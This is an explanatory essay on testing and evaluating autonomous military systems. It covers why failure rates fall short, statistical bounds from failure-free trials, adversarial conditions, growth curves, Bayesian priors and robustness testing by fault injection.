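# Measuring the performance of autonomous military systems beyond failure rates

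## What failure rates record and what they leave out

An autonomous military system is a defence system that chooses some of its own actions in situations nobody fully scripted, with or without human supervision. Examples include unmanned ships that steer themselves across oceans, guns that fire on incoming mortar rounds without waiting for an order, and ground vehicles that keep station beside a column of tanks. When armed forces decide whether equipment is good enough to buy and send into combat, they have long relied in part, for most equipment, on how often it breaks. Failure rates are a sensible starting point for judging a truck engine, but they are a weaker guide to a machine that has to interpret sensor data, because it can fail a mission while every component works.

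### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

Automatic and autonomous systems differ by degree. In *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, a paper for the STAT Center of Excellence, a US test-design centre at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, Middleton (2021) starts with a coffee pot on a timer and a radar that sweeps on a schedule. A thermostat reacts to what it senses, but by a simple rule. An unmanned submarine that has to classify an approaching object as "enemy submarine" or "pod of whales" has a harder task. Middleton counts a system as autonomous if it can operate in situations that its makers did not fully anticipate or test, has some degree of self-direction, and can cause danger or cost when it goes wrong. In *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, Gorman and Payne (2019) distinguish autonomous systems by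 their rules, which are more abstract than the physical situation. An autonomous system must therefore first turn its sensor readings into a description to which the rules can apply.

The definition for weapons is narrower. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs US policy, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from its operator. This definition depends on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out. International forums have no agreed definition, and even in the American debate the term has no settled meaning, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the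 directive within 90 days, and *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for extending the definition to the software that picks targets and commands the drones. Little of this matters for measurement, because an unmanned supply truck poses most of the same problems for testers even though the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms.

Artificial intelligence is distinct from autonomy, though people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes. The department's AI strategy, quoted in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or drawing conclusions. A program that flags vehicles in satellite photographs for an analyst fits that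 definition but takes no action of its own. A defence official also told Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI. How many will not depends on how AI is defined. The guidebook counts complex hand-written rules as AI alongside machine learning, and under that definition autonomous systems without AI must be rare.

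### The standard reliability measures

A failure rate is the number of recorded failures per hour, per mission or per demand, under a stated definition of failure. The mean time between failures is the total operating time divided by the number of failures. If three vehicles run for 400 hours each and log four failures between them, the mean time between failures is 1,200 hours divided by four, or 300 hours, and the failure rate is one failure per 300 hours. Defence testers generally count only the failures that matter in operations, such as those that end a mission or force an abort, and leave out minor faults such as a blown cabin lamp, according to the National Research Council's chapter *Reliability Metrics* (2015).

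Getting from that average to the chance of completing a mission takes three assumptions, which the National Research Council sets out. Repair returns a vehicle to a state as good as new. Every vehicle in the test has the same distribution of times to failure. And that distribution is exponential, with a single constant failure rate λ. The probability of running for a time t without a failure is then

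R(t) = e^(−λt) = e^(−t / mean time between failures)

which for a 24-hour mission in the example gives e^(−0.08), or about 92%. An exponential distribution has no memory: a vehicle with 500 hours behind it is as likely to get through the next hour as one fresh from the factory.

Availability is the long-run share of time in which a system can perform its assigned mission, so it takes repair time into account. If a vehicle runs for an average of 300 hours between failures and each failure puts it out of action for an average of 20 hours, its availability is 300 / 320, or about 94%, ignoring planned maintenance. Reliability growth is the improvement in such figures as engineers trace failures to their causes and change the design. A programme whose mean time between failures rises from 80 hours in the first test period to 300 in the third shows reliability growth, provided that the testing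 did not get easier. Missiles and bombs work only once, so testers report the share of trials that succeeded, or a lower confidence limit on that share.

Failure rates suit a radio well. It is clear when a radio has died, the cause is usually inside it, a technician can replace the faulty board, and a constant failure rate is plausible where ageing is not a major factor. A constant rate fits an engine less well because engines wear. The National Research Council describes alternatives for such cases, including the Weibull distribution, which can let the failure rate rise with age, and the assumption that replacing one part among many leaves a machine "as bad as old". But a seized engine is as clear a failure as a dead radio, so its failure rate can still be calculated.

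Engineers can also combine figures for separate parts. Gorman and Payne explain that engineers define a subsystem's reliability as the probability that it functions to an expected level, given assumptions about the subsystems around it. Engineers can then study each subsystem alone and join the results in a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate the probability of an overall failure from the probabilities of elementary ones. If a ship has two engines that fail independently, each with a 5% chance of failing on a voyage, the chance of losing both is 0.25%.

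Even for ordinary equipment the number describes less than it seems to. There is no single true mean time between failures for any system, the National Research Council stresses, because reliability varies with stress, maintenance and use, and an estimate from one test represents the circumstances of that test alone. (A short test with few failures also leaves a wide margin of statistical error, which is a separate matter.)

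### Faults, failures and wrong decisions

A component fault occurs when a part stops meeting its specification. A system failure occurs when the system as a whole does not do what its users intended. Either can happen without the other. A ship that loses one engine and finishes the voyage on the second has had a component fault but no system failure. Middleton mentions a counter-mortar system that uses up all its ammunition on flocks of birds, which is a system failure without a component fault. The software wrongly classifies the birds as threats, and the system has no ammunition left when real mortar rounds arrive. A maintenance log would show no fault, because the radar, loader and gun all work to specification.

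American policy already treats such an event as a failure. The Department of Defense's directive defines failure to include any inability of a system to perform as intended, and it lists jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible causes, along with malfunctions. One could therefore argue that the failure rate is enough on its own, provided that evaluators count every wrong decision as a failure and divide the total by hours as before.

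Counting such shots as failures would at least stop the gun that shoots at birds from getting a perfect score, but the assumptions behind the failure rate would no longer hold well. If the gun fires whenever a flock crosses its field of view, its hourly failure rate depends mostly on how many birds flew over the range that week. Restarting the gun does not repair it, because the same software will be running when the next flock appears. Unlike the radio's failures, which came from wear and chance inside the box, the gun's failures are triggered by particular scenes outside it, and hours of operation are a poor measure of how many such scenes it has met. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing autonomous and AI-enabled systems, gives a reason to expect this. Such systems often derive their logic from patterns in training data, and their performance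 can depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate.

A bare count of failures also favours a gun that never fires, because it can never fire at birds or other unintended targets. The directive addresses this by specifying that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

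Gorman and Payne object for a different reason. They write about unmanned ships, using the example of *Sea Hunter*, a US vessel launched in 2016 that can make extended ocean voyages without a crew. They argue that a fault tree suits a machine that follows a fixed procedure, because a disturbance either breaks the procedure or does not. An unmanned ship has to detect trouble, respond to it and recover, so the damage from any one fault depends on how quickly the ship detects it and what it does next. This links probability and severity, which a fault tree treats separately. Gorman and Payne would measure how often disturbances cause losses of capability, how large those losses are, and how quickly and completely the ship recovers from them. Their argument is conceptual and rests on no trial results. They accept that ordinary probabilistic analysis suits redundant machinery.

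### Robustness, flexibility and predictability

An unmanned truck that carries water to an outpost might have an operating envelope of dirt roads, daylight and light rain, meaning that its makers have specified it for those conditions and shown that it works in them. Robustness is how well a system keeps up its performance when conditions worsen or parts fail. The truck shows robustness if heavy rain falls and mud covers one of its two cameras, but it still arrives, twenty minutes late. Flexibility is how well a system changes its behaviour to reach its objective when the task, the environment or the adversary changes. The truck shows flexibility if the bridge on its route is gone and it turns back, finds a ford and delivers the water.

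Predictability is how accurately a specified person or model can forecast what a system will do in given conditions. For example, a dispatcher might write down before each run which route a truck will take and whether it will arrive. A predictable system isn't always robust, and a flexible one isn't always predictable. A truck that parks whenever it starts to rain is easy to forecast but not robust, while a truck that can take many different detours may be very flexible but hard for the dispatcher to forecast.

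A missing bridge is a novelty if nothing in the truck's design or training covered missing bridges, and merely a change if its makers had trained it on broken routes. The performance boundary is the region between light rain and a cloudburst where a little more rain turns successful runs into failed ones. Run-to-run variance is the spread of outcomes when the same run is repeated under the same stated conditions, and it limits how good any forecast from those conditions can be. The dispatcher and the truck form a human-machine team because they pursue one goal and coordinate their actions. Her reliance on the truck is calibrated if she accepts its choice of route when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

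Authors do not use these words consistently. *Broad Utility* (Middlebrooks, 2019), a US Army captain's study of how to design equipment for changing conditions, defines flexibility as the ability of a system to be changed by someone outside it. A truck whose crew can bolt on a different radio is flexible in that sense, even if it cannot steer itself around an obstacle. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of computer scientists, calls something close to this configurability and uses adaptability for a system's capacity to adjust itself. It defines robustness as the ability to cope with hardware faults, software faults and incorrect input, while Middlebrooks defines it more broadly as the ability to keep specified parameters unchanged despite any change inside or outside the system. The current international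 standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, lists reliability and flexibility separately among its nine characteristics and does not list predictability. From here on, flexibility means a change that the system makes in its own behaviour, and robustness means performance that holds up under worse conditions or broken parts.

Middlebrooks also offers some evidence that the distinction between plain performance and qualities such as adaptability and robustness matters less than one might hope. In 533 field observations of 186 pieces of equipment, ratings for observed performance correlated at 0.63 with ratings for adaptability and at 0.56 with ratings for environmental robustness. Middlebrooks concludes that this supports designing equipment to be flexible and robust. It may support that, but the ratings are assessors' scores, and an assessor who likes a piece of equipment may well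 rate it higher on everything.

### Performance, effectiveness and suitability

Defence testers sort their measures into three categories, which Middleton adopts from general acquisition practice. A measure of performance describes what the system itself does, such as its speed, range and position error. A measure of effectiveness describes what the system contributes to the mission in its expected surroundings, alongside other weapons, sensors and command posts. A measure of suitability describes how well a unit can support the system in the field, and this category includes reliability, along with maintainability and availability. So even under the traditional scheme, a good failure rate is evidence that a unit can keep the system running, not that the system is useful in battle.

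Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design, mainly to find defects and compare the system with its specifications. Operational testing examines whether military users can carry out their missions with the system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense requires both for autonomous weapons. Under its 2024 manual, operational testers judge a system's effectiveness and suitability, as well as its survivability and lethality where these apply. They examine an AI model together with the rest of the system and its operators, and they look at how often the system performs unintended tasks, which is one of several additions that official guidance has made to the older measures.

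### A vehicle out of formation

Middleton imagines an autonomous ground vehicle that escorts a force of crewed vehicles, warns them of mines, armour and aircraft, and jams enemy electronics. To do this, it must hold its place in the formation as the force moves. Middleton rejects a first version of the requirement, that it keep its assigned position for 95% of manoeuvre operations, as too vague to verify, and sets specific limits instead. The vehicle must stay between 400 and 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle, and between 600 and 1,200 metres ahead or behind. It must start moving within 10 seconds of that vehicle and match that vehicle's velocity to within 5 metres per second and 10 degrees. When out of position, it must start back within 10 seconds and send a message giving the reason.

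Middleton gives eight properties of a good measure to show why the obvious choice here, the percentage of mission time that the vehicle spends in formation, is a bad one. A measure should be relevant, conveying an important fact about the capability, and specific to one capability. Testers should be able to obtain it easily, without complex calculation, and it should be clear how they arrive at the value. It should also be precise enough to register small but meaningful changes, repeatable, standardised enough to use on similar systems, and traceable to an actual requirement, so that it can show whether the system meets it.

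Percentage of time in formation falls short on three of the eight criteria. It is imprecise, because a vehicle that spends a tenth of the mission outside its band scores 90% whether it is 20 metres or three kilometres away. It is not easy to obtain, since testers must first compute where the vehicle should have been at every moment. It also lacks relevance, because testers cannot tell from it why the vehicle was out of place.

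As a replacement, Middleton proposes recording three things over time: the vehicle's actual spacing from the nearest friendly vehicle, in metres; its perceived spacing, as computed by its own software; and the status of its safety and obstacle warnings. The table applies these records to the sideways band of 400 to 800 metres, using invented readings.

| Actual spacing | Perceived spacing | Warning | What testers find on the ground | Interpretation |
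|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 700 m | Off | Nothing in the way | Perception error |
| 1,000 m | 1,000 m | On | A deep ditch | Correct obstacle avoidance |
| 1,000 m | 1,000 m | On | Open ground | A safety rule applied where it should not have |
| 820 m | 820 m | Off | Open ground | A small miss that the user may accept |

Every row counts as time out of formation, but each calls for a different response. In the first, developers should work on how the vehicle establishes its position, while in the second they should leave it alone. The first row also shows a weakness in the requirement that the vehicle report when it is out of place. The vehicle would have sent no message, because its software computed a position inside the band.

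Besides the three records, testers need their own account of the terrain to compare with the vehicle's data, because the second and third rows are identical without it. They also need access to the vehicle's internal computations, which a count of breakdowns does not require. Middleton recommends runtime assurance, a family of methods for monitoring a system while it operates, as a source of such data. Because the vehicle is imaginary, the example shows what the records could distinguish, but not how cleanly they would do so on a real vehicle, where perception errors and obstacles can coincide.

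A vehicle that keeps formation perfectly might still be of little use, because its job is to jam. A position in the middle of the permitted band can be bad for jamming a particular radar. Middleton would therefore measure effectiveness by the distance between the vehicle's actual position and the best position for electronic warfare, given where friendly and enemy forces are at the time. That requires someone to calculate the best position throughout the mission. Middleton acknowledges this limitation, which is much like one of the complaints about percentage of time in formation.

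## What a low failure rate can and cannot prove

Suppose the unmanned water truck has completed 300 test missions without a failure, and a commander has to decide whether to rely on it in a war. The clean record is good evidence for some purposes, but it supports a much weaker claim than "this truck does not fail". The claim is weaker still if the testers counted only broken parts as failures, or if conditions in the war will differ from those on the test range.

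### Good parts and bad decisions

An invented version of the truck has five essential parts: an engine, a gearbox, brakes, a camera and a computer. Each has a 0.99 probability of lasting the mission, they fail independently, and the truck needs all five. Reliability engineers describe such parts as being in series, and multiply the individual probabilities:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.951

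The hardware therefore survives about 95% of missions. Suppose also that when the hardware works, the software makes the right decisions all the way to the outpost only 70% of the time. The probability that the water arrives is then 0.951 × 0.70, or about 0.67. Raising the reliability of each part to 0.999 would increase this only to just under 0.70, and even perfect parts could not raise it above 0.70. With the original parts, raising the software's success rate to 80% would increase the probability to 0.76.

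A reliability engineer could fairly treat the software as a sixth part in the series, with a reliability of 0.70, and the arithmetic would be the same. That number comes from a different kind of measurement, though. A manufacturer can run engines on a test stand and get a figure that more or less carries over to the truck, but nobody can measure how good a decision is without specifying the scene in which the truck has to make it.

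Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) pointed out in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* that programs that plan a course of action can fail even after programmers have fixed every bug, because of how such programs work. They therefore defined reliability as the probability that a system successfully plans and executes a response to each request before a deadline. Road vehicles now have one standard, ISO 26262, for hazards from malfunctioning electronics and another, ISO 21448, for hazards from equipment that works as designed but cannot handle the situation, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

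Two crashes in which Teslas on autopilot drove into stationary fire engines probably belong to the second kind. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues discuss them in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper for the Pentagon from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres. A moving Tesla's radar gives many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers made the autopilot ignore those signals and left stationary obstacles to the driver. Sparrow and colleagues wrote before the accident investigations had finished, but they judged that the Teslas, and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian at night, had likely behaved as intended, in which case a search for broken parts would have found none.

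### What 300 clean missions support

Let p be the probability of failure on any one mission, under whatever definition of failure the testers use. If missions are independent, the chance of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 300 missions the bound is 3 / 300, or 1%. A truck that fails on average once in a hundred missions would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing all 300 without a failure. The tested truck's true failure rate may be far below 1%, but 300 missions without a failure are too few to show that. A single failure raises the number of missions needed to support "below 1%" from 299 to 473.

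A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for water deliveries, but it is much too high for a gun firing on its own side. Sparrow and colleagues mention that the US military fields equipment containing explosives only after analysts have estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure at below one in a million, or sometimes one in ten million. By the rule of three over n, showing that the probability is below one in a million by trial alone would take three million trials without such a failure.

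The best-known application of this arithmetic is to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. This would show only that the cars' death rate is no higher than the human rate. To estimate the cars' rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars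 injure no more people per mile than human drivers do.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes the estimates of billions of miles from models by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo. Using crash data, Young calculated that only millions of miles would be enough in California, the United States as a whole and China, although Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its fatal crash rate is already so low. The lower estimates do not help military testers much, because an army with a few dozen prototypes would struggle to drive even millions of miles, and Sweden's figure shows how quickly the requirement grows with a stricter standard.

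The targets for flight software are stricter still. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. They calculated that testers running one copy of the system would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With ten copies, which they considered about the most that budgets usually allow, the wait would be 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testers can hardly demonstrate such levels statistically. Few unmanned trucks have to meet a one-in-a-billion target, so for most military systems this argument applies to rare catastrophes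 and not to everyday performance.

All of these figures assume that the trials are independent, and field trials often aren't. The 300 missions might have come in 30 batches of ten, with the same route and weather within each batch. If the truck would always succeed or fail on a whole batch, the testers would have only 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the upper bound would be about 10%, not 1%. This is an extreme case, but Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, showed that in the worst case ignoring even slight correlation can produce dangerously optimistic claims. In another paper of the same year, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they found situations in which a failure-free record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures, because a long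 run of successes can be a sign that the tests were near-copies of each other. They also found that the independence assumption is sometimes conservative, so testers need to check it for each programme.

### The mix of conditions

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli note that its faults are present from the start, and that it produces errors at random only because it receives a random sequence of inputs from its environment. A software failure rate therefore depends on the environment as much as on the program, and it changes when the environment changes.

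Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the truck fails on 1% of ordinary missions and on 40% of missions in which an enemy jams its navigation signals. Its overall failure rate is a weighted average of the two:

overall rate = (share unjammed × 1%) + (share jammed × 40%)

| Share of missions jammed | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 20.5% |
| 100% | 40% |

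A test programme in which 2% of missions are jammed would measure a failure rate of 1.8%. If the enemy jams half of the truck's missions in the war, the same truck with the same software will fail on 20.5% of all its wartime missions, more than eleven times as often. The 1.8% rate was still correct for the mix of missions that the testers ran.

The obvious remedy is to report each condition separately, which the National Research Council allows for when it describes reliability metrics for individual sets of operating conditions. With separate rates, a planner can recalculate the average for any expected mix. This is a real improvement, but the rarer conditions then have very little data behind them. In a programme of 300 missions with 2% jammed, only six missions are jammed. If the truck happened to succeed on all six, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate under jamming would be 39%. (The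 3 / n shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers, so this comes from the exact formula.)

To report separate failure rates, testers also have to know which conditions to separate. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense gives the example of an autonomous surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS. Its makers designed it for a low-intensity conflict, but commanders later need it in a war where GPS is unavailable. Such changes are normal in the military. Crews worked out how to use the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb against moving vehicles, for example, although it was meant for fixed targets such as buildings. An autonomous system may have no crew to adapt how it is used, and the department expects that testers will have to establish whether the system can cope with the change.

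### An enemy who chooses the conditions

Rain falls on a truck whether or not the truck handles it well, but an enemy who discovers that jamming works will jam as often as possible, which moves the truck towards the bottom row of the table. The relevant measure is then the truck's performance in the worst condition the enemy can create, and an average over test missions may be a very poor guide to that. The counter-mortar gun that used up its ammunition on birds might have a low failure rate at a site with few birds, but an enemy who heard about the problem could look for something cheap that resembles a flock.

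A system that rarely fails against conventional opponents can still lose almost every time to one trained to exploit it. Tests against strong conventional players would have put the failure rate of KataGo, then a leading program for the board game Go, close to zero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of games against it at settings where it plays better than any human. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs with no further training. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack remained vulnerable.

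Wang and colleagues could practise against the Go program KataGo more freely than an enemy can usually practise against a weapon, so their 97% win rate does not predict how often an attack would succeed on the battlefield. Their result does show that a system can perform excellently on average and still have a weakness that opponents can find and exploit repeatedly. It also suggests that secrecy gives limited protection, since the attack also worked against programs on which nobody had practised it.

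A shared weakness also undermines redundancy. A ship's second engine is a good backup only if it fails independently of the first, and two guns with the same software and training do not fail independently when they encounter the same decoy. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines of one design could all fail in the same way across a whole force, possibly at the same moment. Writing the software twice only partly solves this, because Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

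### More situations than anyone can test

The number of situations an autonomous system might face grows very quickly with the number of factors that can vary. Thirty factors with only two settings each, such as rain or no rain, produce about a billion combinations, and forty produce about a trillion. The Department of Defense thinks real systems could easily face billions to trillions of situations. It lists ten factors for weather alone, before counting those for terrain, traffic, friendly forces and the enemy.

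Sparrow and colleagues call this the state-space explosion, where a state is a combination of the machine's inputs, the contents of its memory, its mission and its possible actions. They conclude that testing even a representative sample is impossible, but the number of states alone does not justify that conclusion. The 3 / n bound does not depend on how many situations are possible, so 300 missions drawn at random from a trillion situations support the same bound as 300 drawn from a thousand, just as an opinion poll does not need more respondents in a larger country.

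A random sample of missions requires a list of situations and the probability of each. Sparrow and colleagues' better argument is that, for autonomous systems, these probabilities are likely to be unknown even without an adversary. Pollsters, by contrast, can at least get a list of voters to sample from. Even a perfect random sample would only bound the average failure rate, so a rare situation in which the truck always fails could easily go unseen.

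Engineers have long dealt with large state spaces through design of experiments, a branch of statistics in which they test a few well-chosen points and infer the rest. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Tate and Sparrow (2018) use the example of a new car tyre, which doesn't need testing on every combination of road surface, temperature, water and bend because the physics is well understood. They give four conditions for the method to work: testers must know which factors matter, there must not be too many factors, performance must change smoothly between the tested points, and testers must know in advance where to look for any abrupt changes. A tyre that grips well at 10 and 20 degrees will also grip at 15, but a truck that recognises a bridge at noon and at dusk might still miss it at four o'clock, when the sun is directly behind it. Tate and Sparrow therefore recommend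 that test programmes look for problems using tools that direct testing towards suspicious regions, which is the idea behind searching for a performance boundary.

The Department of Defense is more hopeful, and its guidebook recommends design of experiments as an efficient way to explore the operating conditions of autonomous systems. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Sparrow and colleagues exempt simple systems from their argument. Ordinary testing works well on anti-lock brakes, for example, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold. Their argument applies to systems that build up their own picture of the world and invent courses of action.

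For complex systems, IDA's researchers would stop relying on mission results alone. They want instruments inside the software so that testers can see whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. They also want a written argument that combines all the available evidence, with failure counts as one kind among several. The precedent is the way the military already clears explosives.

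### Counting wrong decisions as failures

Reliability engineers have a good reply to much of this, because the mathematics does not require a failure to be a broken part. The Department of Defense proposes in its guidebook that testers track incorrect decisions and losses of control along with major and minor failures, and analyse them all with the same statistics. A programme office could then record a friendly-fire shot, such as those by Patriot batteries in 2003, in the same database as a seized pump.

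Defining failure by the mission's outcome solves the problem with the five parts in series. If a mission fails whenever the water does not arrive, the hypothetical truck has a failure rate of about 33%, so no one would mistake it for a truck that works 95% of the time. Counting failures per decision or per mission instead of per hour also suits a gun whose errors depend on how many flocks it encounters. Salako and Muhammad use such a count for safety-critical decisions by cars, arguing that hours suit systems that run continuously.

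To measure how often a system makes wrong decisions, someone has to judge which decisions were wrong. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can allow a self-driving car's planned move or intervene. When the monitor allows the move, analysts can often watch what happens next. When it intervenes and the car brakes, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation. They face the same problem when an autonomous gun destroys its target, because they can't observe what the target would have done. Salako and Muhammad also found that records which show only that a failure occurred, without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

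Borderline cases are also open to argument. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda et al., 2019) observes that engineers can measure the rate of faults in a chip objectively, but that whether a consequence counts as a failure, and how serious a one, is partly subjective. This leaves engineers some freedom to argue for a milder classification. For example, a 40-minute detour around a harmless puddle could be classed as an incorrect decision or as sensible caution, and a programme manager with a deadline would probably prefer the second. Written rules that testers fix before the trials would limit the problem, though they cannot cover every case.

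### Growth curves and changing tests

A growth curve plots how a system's reliability improves over time. Statisticians fit a model to the curve and extrapolate it to predict when the system will be good enough. The Department of Defense suggests doing this for incorrect decisions and losses of control, and there is some evidence that it can work on a real autonomous system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applied eight growth models to 51 months of data from Waymo's self-driving cars. The data contained 528 disengagements, in which a failure caused control to pass to the human driver. At first the models disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues then corrected each model for its past errors, after which most of the models they compared gave similar forecasts,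 with a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Waymo was updating its software throughout, which made this a harder test than an unchanging system would have been.

Zhao and colleagues recommend such forecasts for planning tests, but advise against using them to decide whether a system is safe. A software update can make a car much worse, and the model's forecast will not reflect this until the next failure. When failures are very rare, that wait is too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They calculated that to meet the standard required of flight software, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

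Most growth-curve models do not account for environmental changes, a limitation that the Department of Defense lists. Suppose that 20% of the invented truck's missions are jammed in the first month of testing and 2% in the sixth, perhaps because another programme has borrowed the jammers. The failure rate falls from 8.8% to 1.8%, and the curve shows an apparent fivefold improvement, although the software has not changed. If the testers instead made the trials harder each month, a truck that was improving could appear to get worse.

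Engineers could draw a separate growth curve for jammed missions, and they probably should for a few important conditions. But showing a failure rate below 1% under jamming would take about 300 jammed missions without a failure, and every other condition that needs its own claim would take as many again. Engineers also cannot draw a curve for a condition that nobody has thought of. The department seems to accept this limit, because its guidebook recommends growth curves for problems of test coverage and safety but does not include them among its methods for coping with changing missions.

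### Adding evidence from before the test

The 3 / n bound uses only the results of the truck's missions, but engineers usually know a good deal about the truck beforehand from simulations, earlier models and design checks. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by starting with a prior probability for each possible failure rate and updating it as results come in. The Department of Defense recommends this approach, and it can save a lot of testing when a system's design is well understood.

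The danger is that a convenient prior can include optimism that nobody has justified. Zhao and colleagues use a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief and the calculation assumes the least favourable prior consistent with it. Suppose that engineers are 90% sure that the truck's failure rate is no higher than 0.1%, and want to be 95% sure that it is below 1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.1% and the remaining 10% just above 1%, where clean missions have the most difficulty ruling it out. After n clean missions,

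odds of meeting the target = (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.999 / 0.99)^n

and these odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 83 missions instead of about 300. If the engineers are only 10% sure beforehand, they need 569. Zhao and colleagues obtain the same pattern for Kalra and Paddock's problem. Where the RAND method requires 275 million miles without a death, they need 69 million with a strong prior belief that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million with a weak one.

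The saving is real, but it depends on a prior belief that somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They concede that nobody has yet found a way to justify priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars. For less demanding targets, such as one failure in a thousand miles for an inspection robot, a strong prior reduces the requirement to fewer than a thousand failure-free miles. The software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood likewise argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Many military tasks need only modest reliability. But an emergency stop may be a poor basis for confidence in a truck under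 fire, because stopping can be the worst thing to do.

Bayesian methods can even apply evidence from one set of conditions to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through the winter and now needs evidence that it will fail in fewer than one in a thousand traffic scenarios in the same city in summer. Under the paper's assumptions, 200 failure-free summer scenarios justify about 84% confidence, and adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 90%. The winter scenarios replace about 120 additional summer ones, but adding more winter driving soon stops helping.

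Even this modest exchange rate depends on being 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues can justify that confidence because, in their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. An army that moves its truck from a quiet test range to a battlefield with jamming is moving to harder conditions, and would need evidence from missions with jamming.

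## Measuring robustness with simulation and deliberate faults

In most robustness tests, testers measure how well a system performs in ordinary conditions, make one condition worse or break one part, run the same mission again, and record how far performance falls. An army can test its truck under jamming this way. The testers don't need to know how often jamming will occur in a war, because they report the loss under jamming separately. However, their choice of what to change and by how much can decide whether a system passes.

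### Baselines and degradation curves

Suppose the water truck delivers on 45 of 50 runs over a dry road, and on 36 of 50 runs over the same road when one of the truck's cameras is muddy. Its deliveries have fallen by nine out of 45, or 20%. The testers have to keep everything except the mud the same. If they also did the muddy-camera runs at dusk, they could not tell whether the mud or the low light caused the drop. They also need enough runs, because a drop from nine deliveries in ten runs to seven in ten could easily be luck.

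Much of this testing takes place in simulators, because real runs are slow and some faults would wreck the vehicle. In a simulator, the control software drives a computer model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, either in a simulator or on a real machine.

If the testers repeat the runs with increasingly thick mud, they can plot performance against thickness. This degradation curve shows whether a truck gets gradually worse or works normally up to some thickness and then stops delivering at all. A single test with thin mud might give both kinds of truck the same score.

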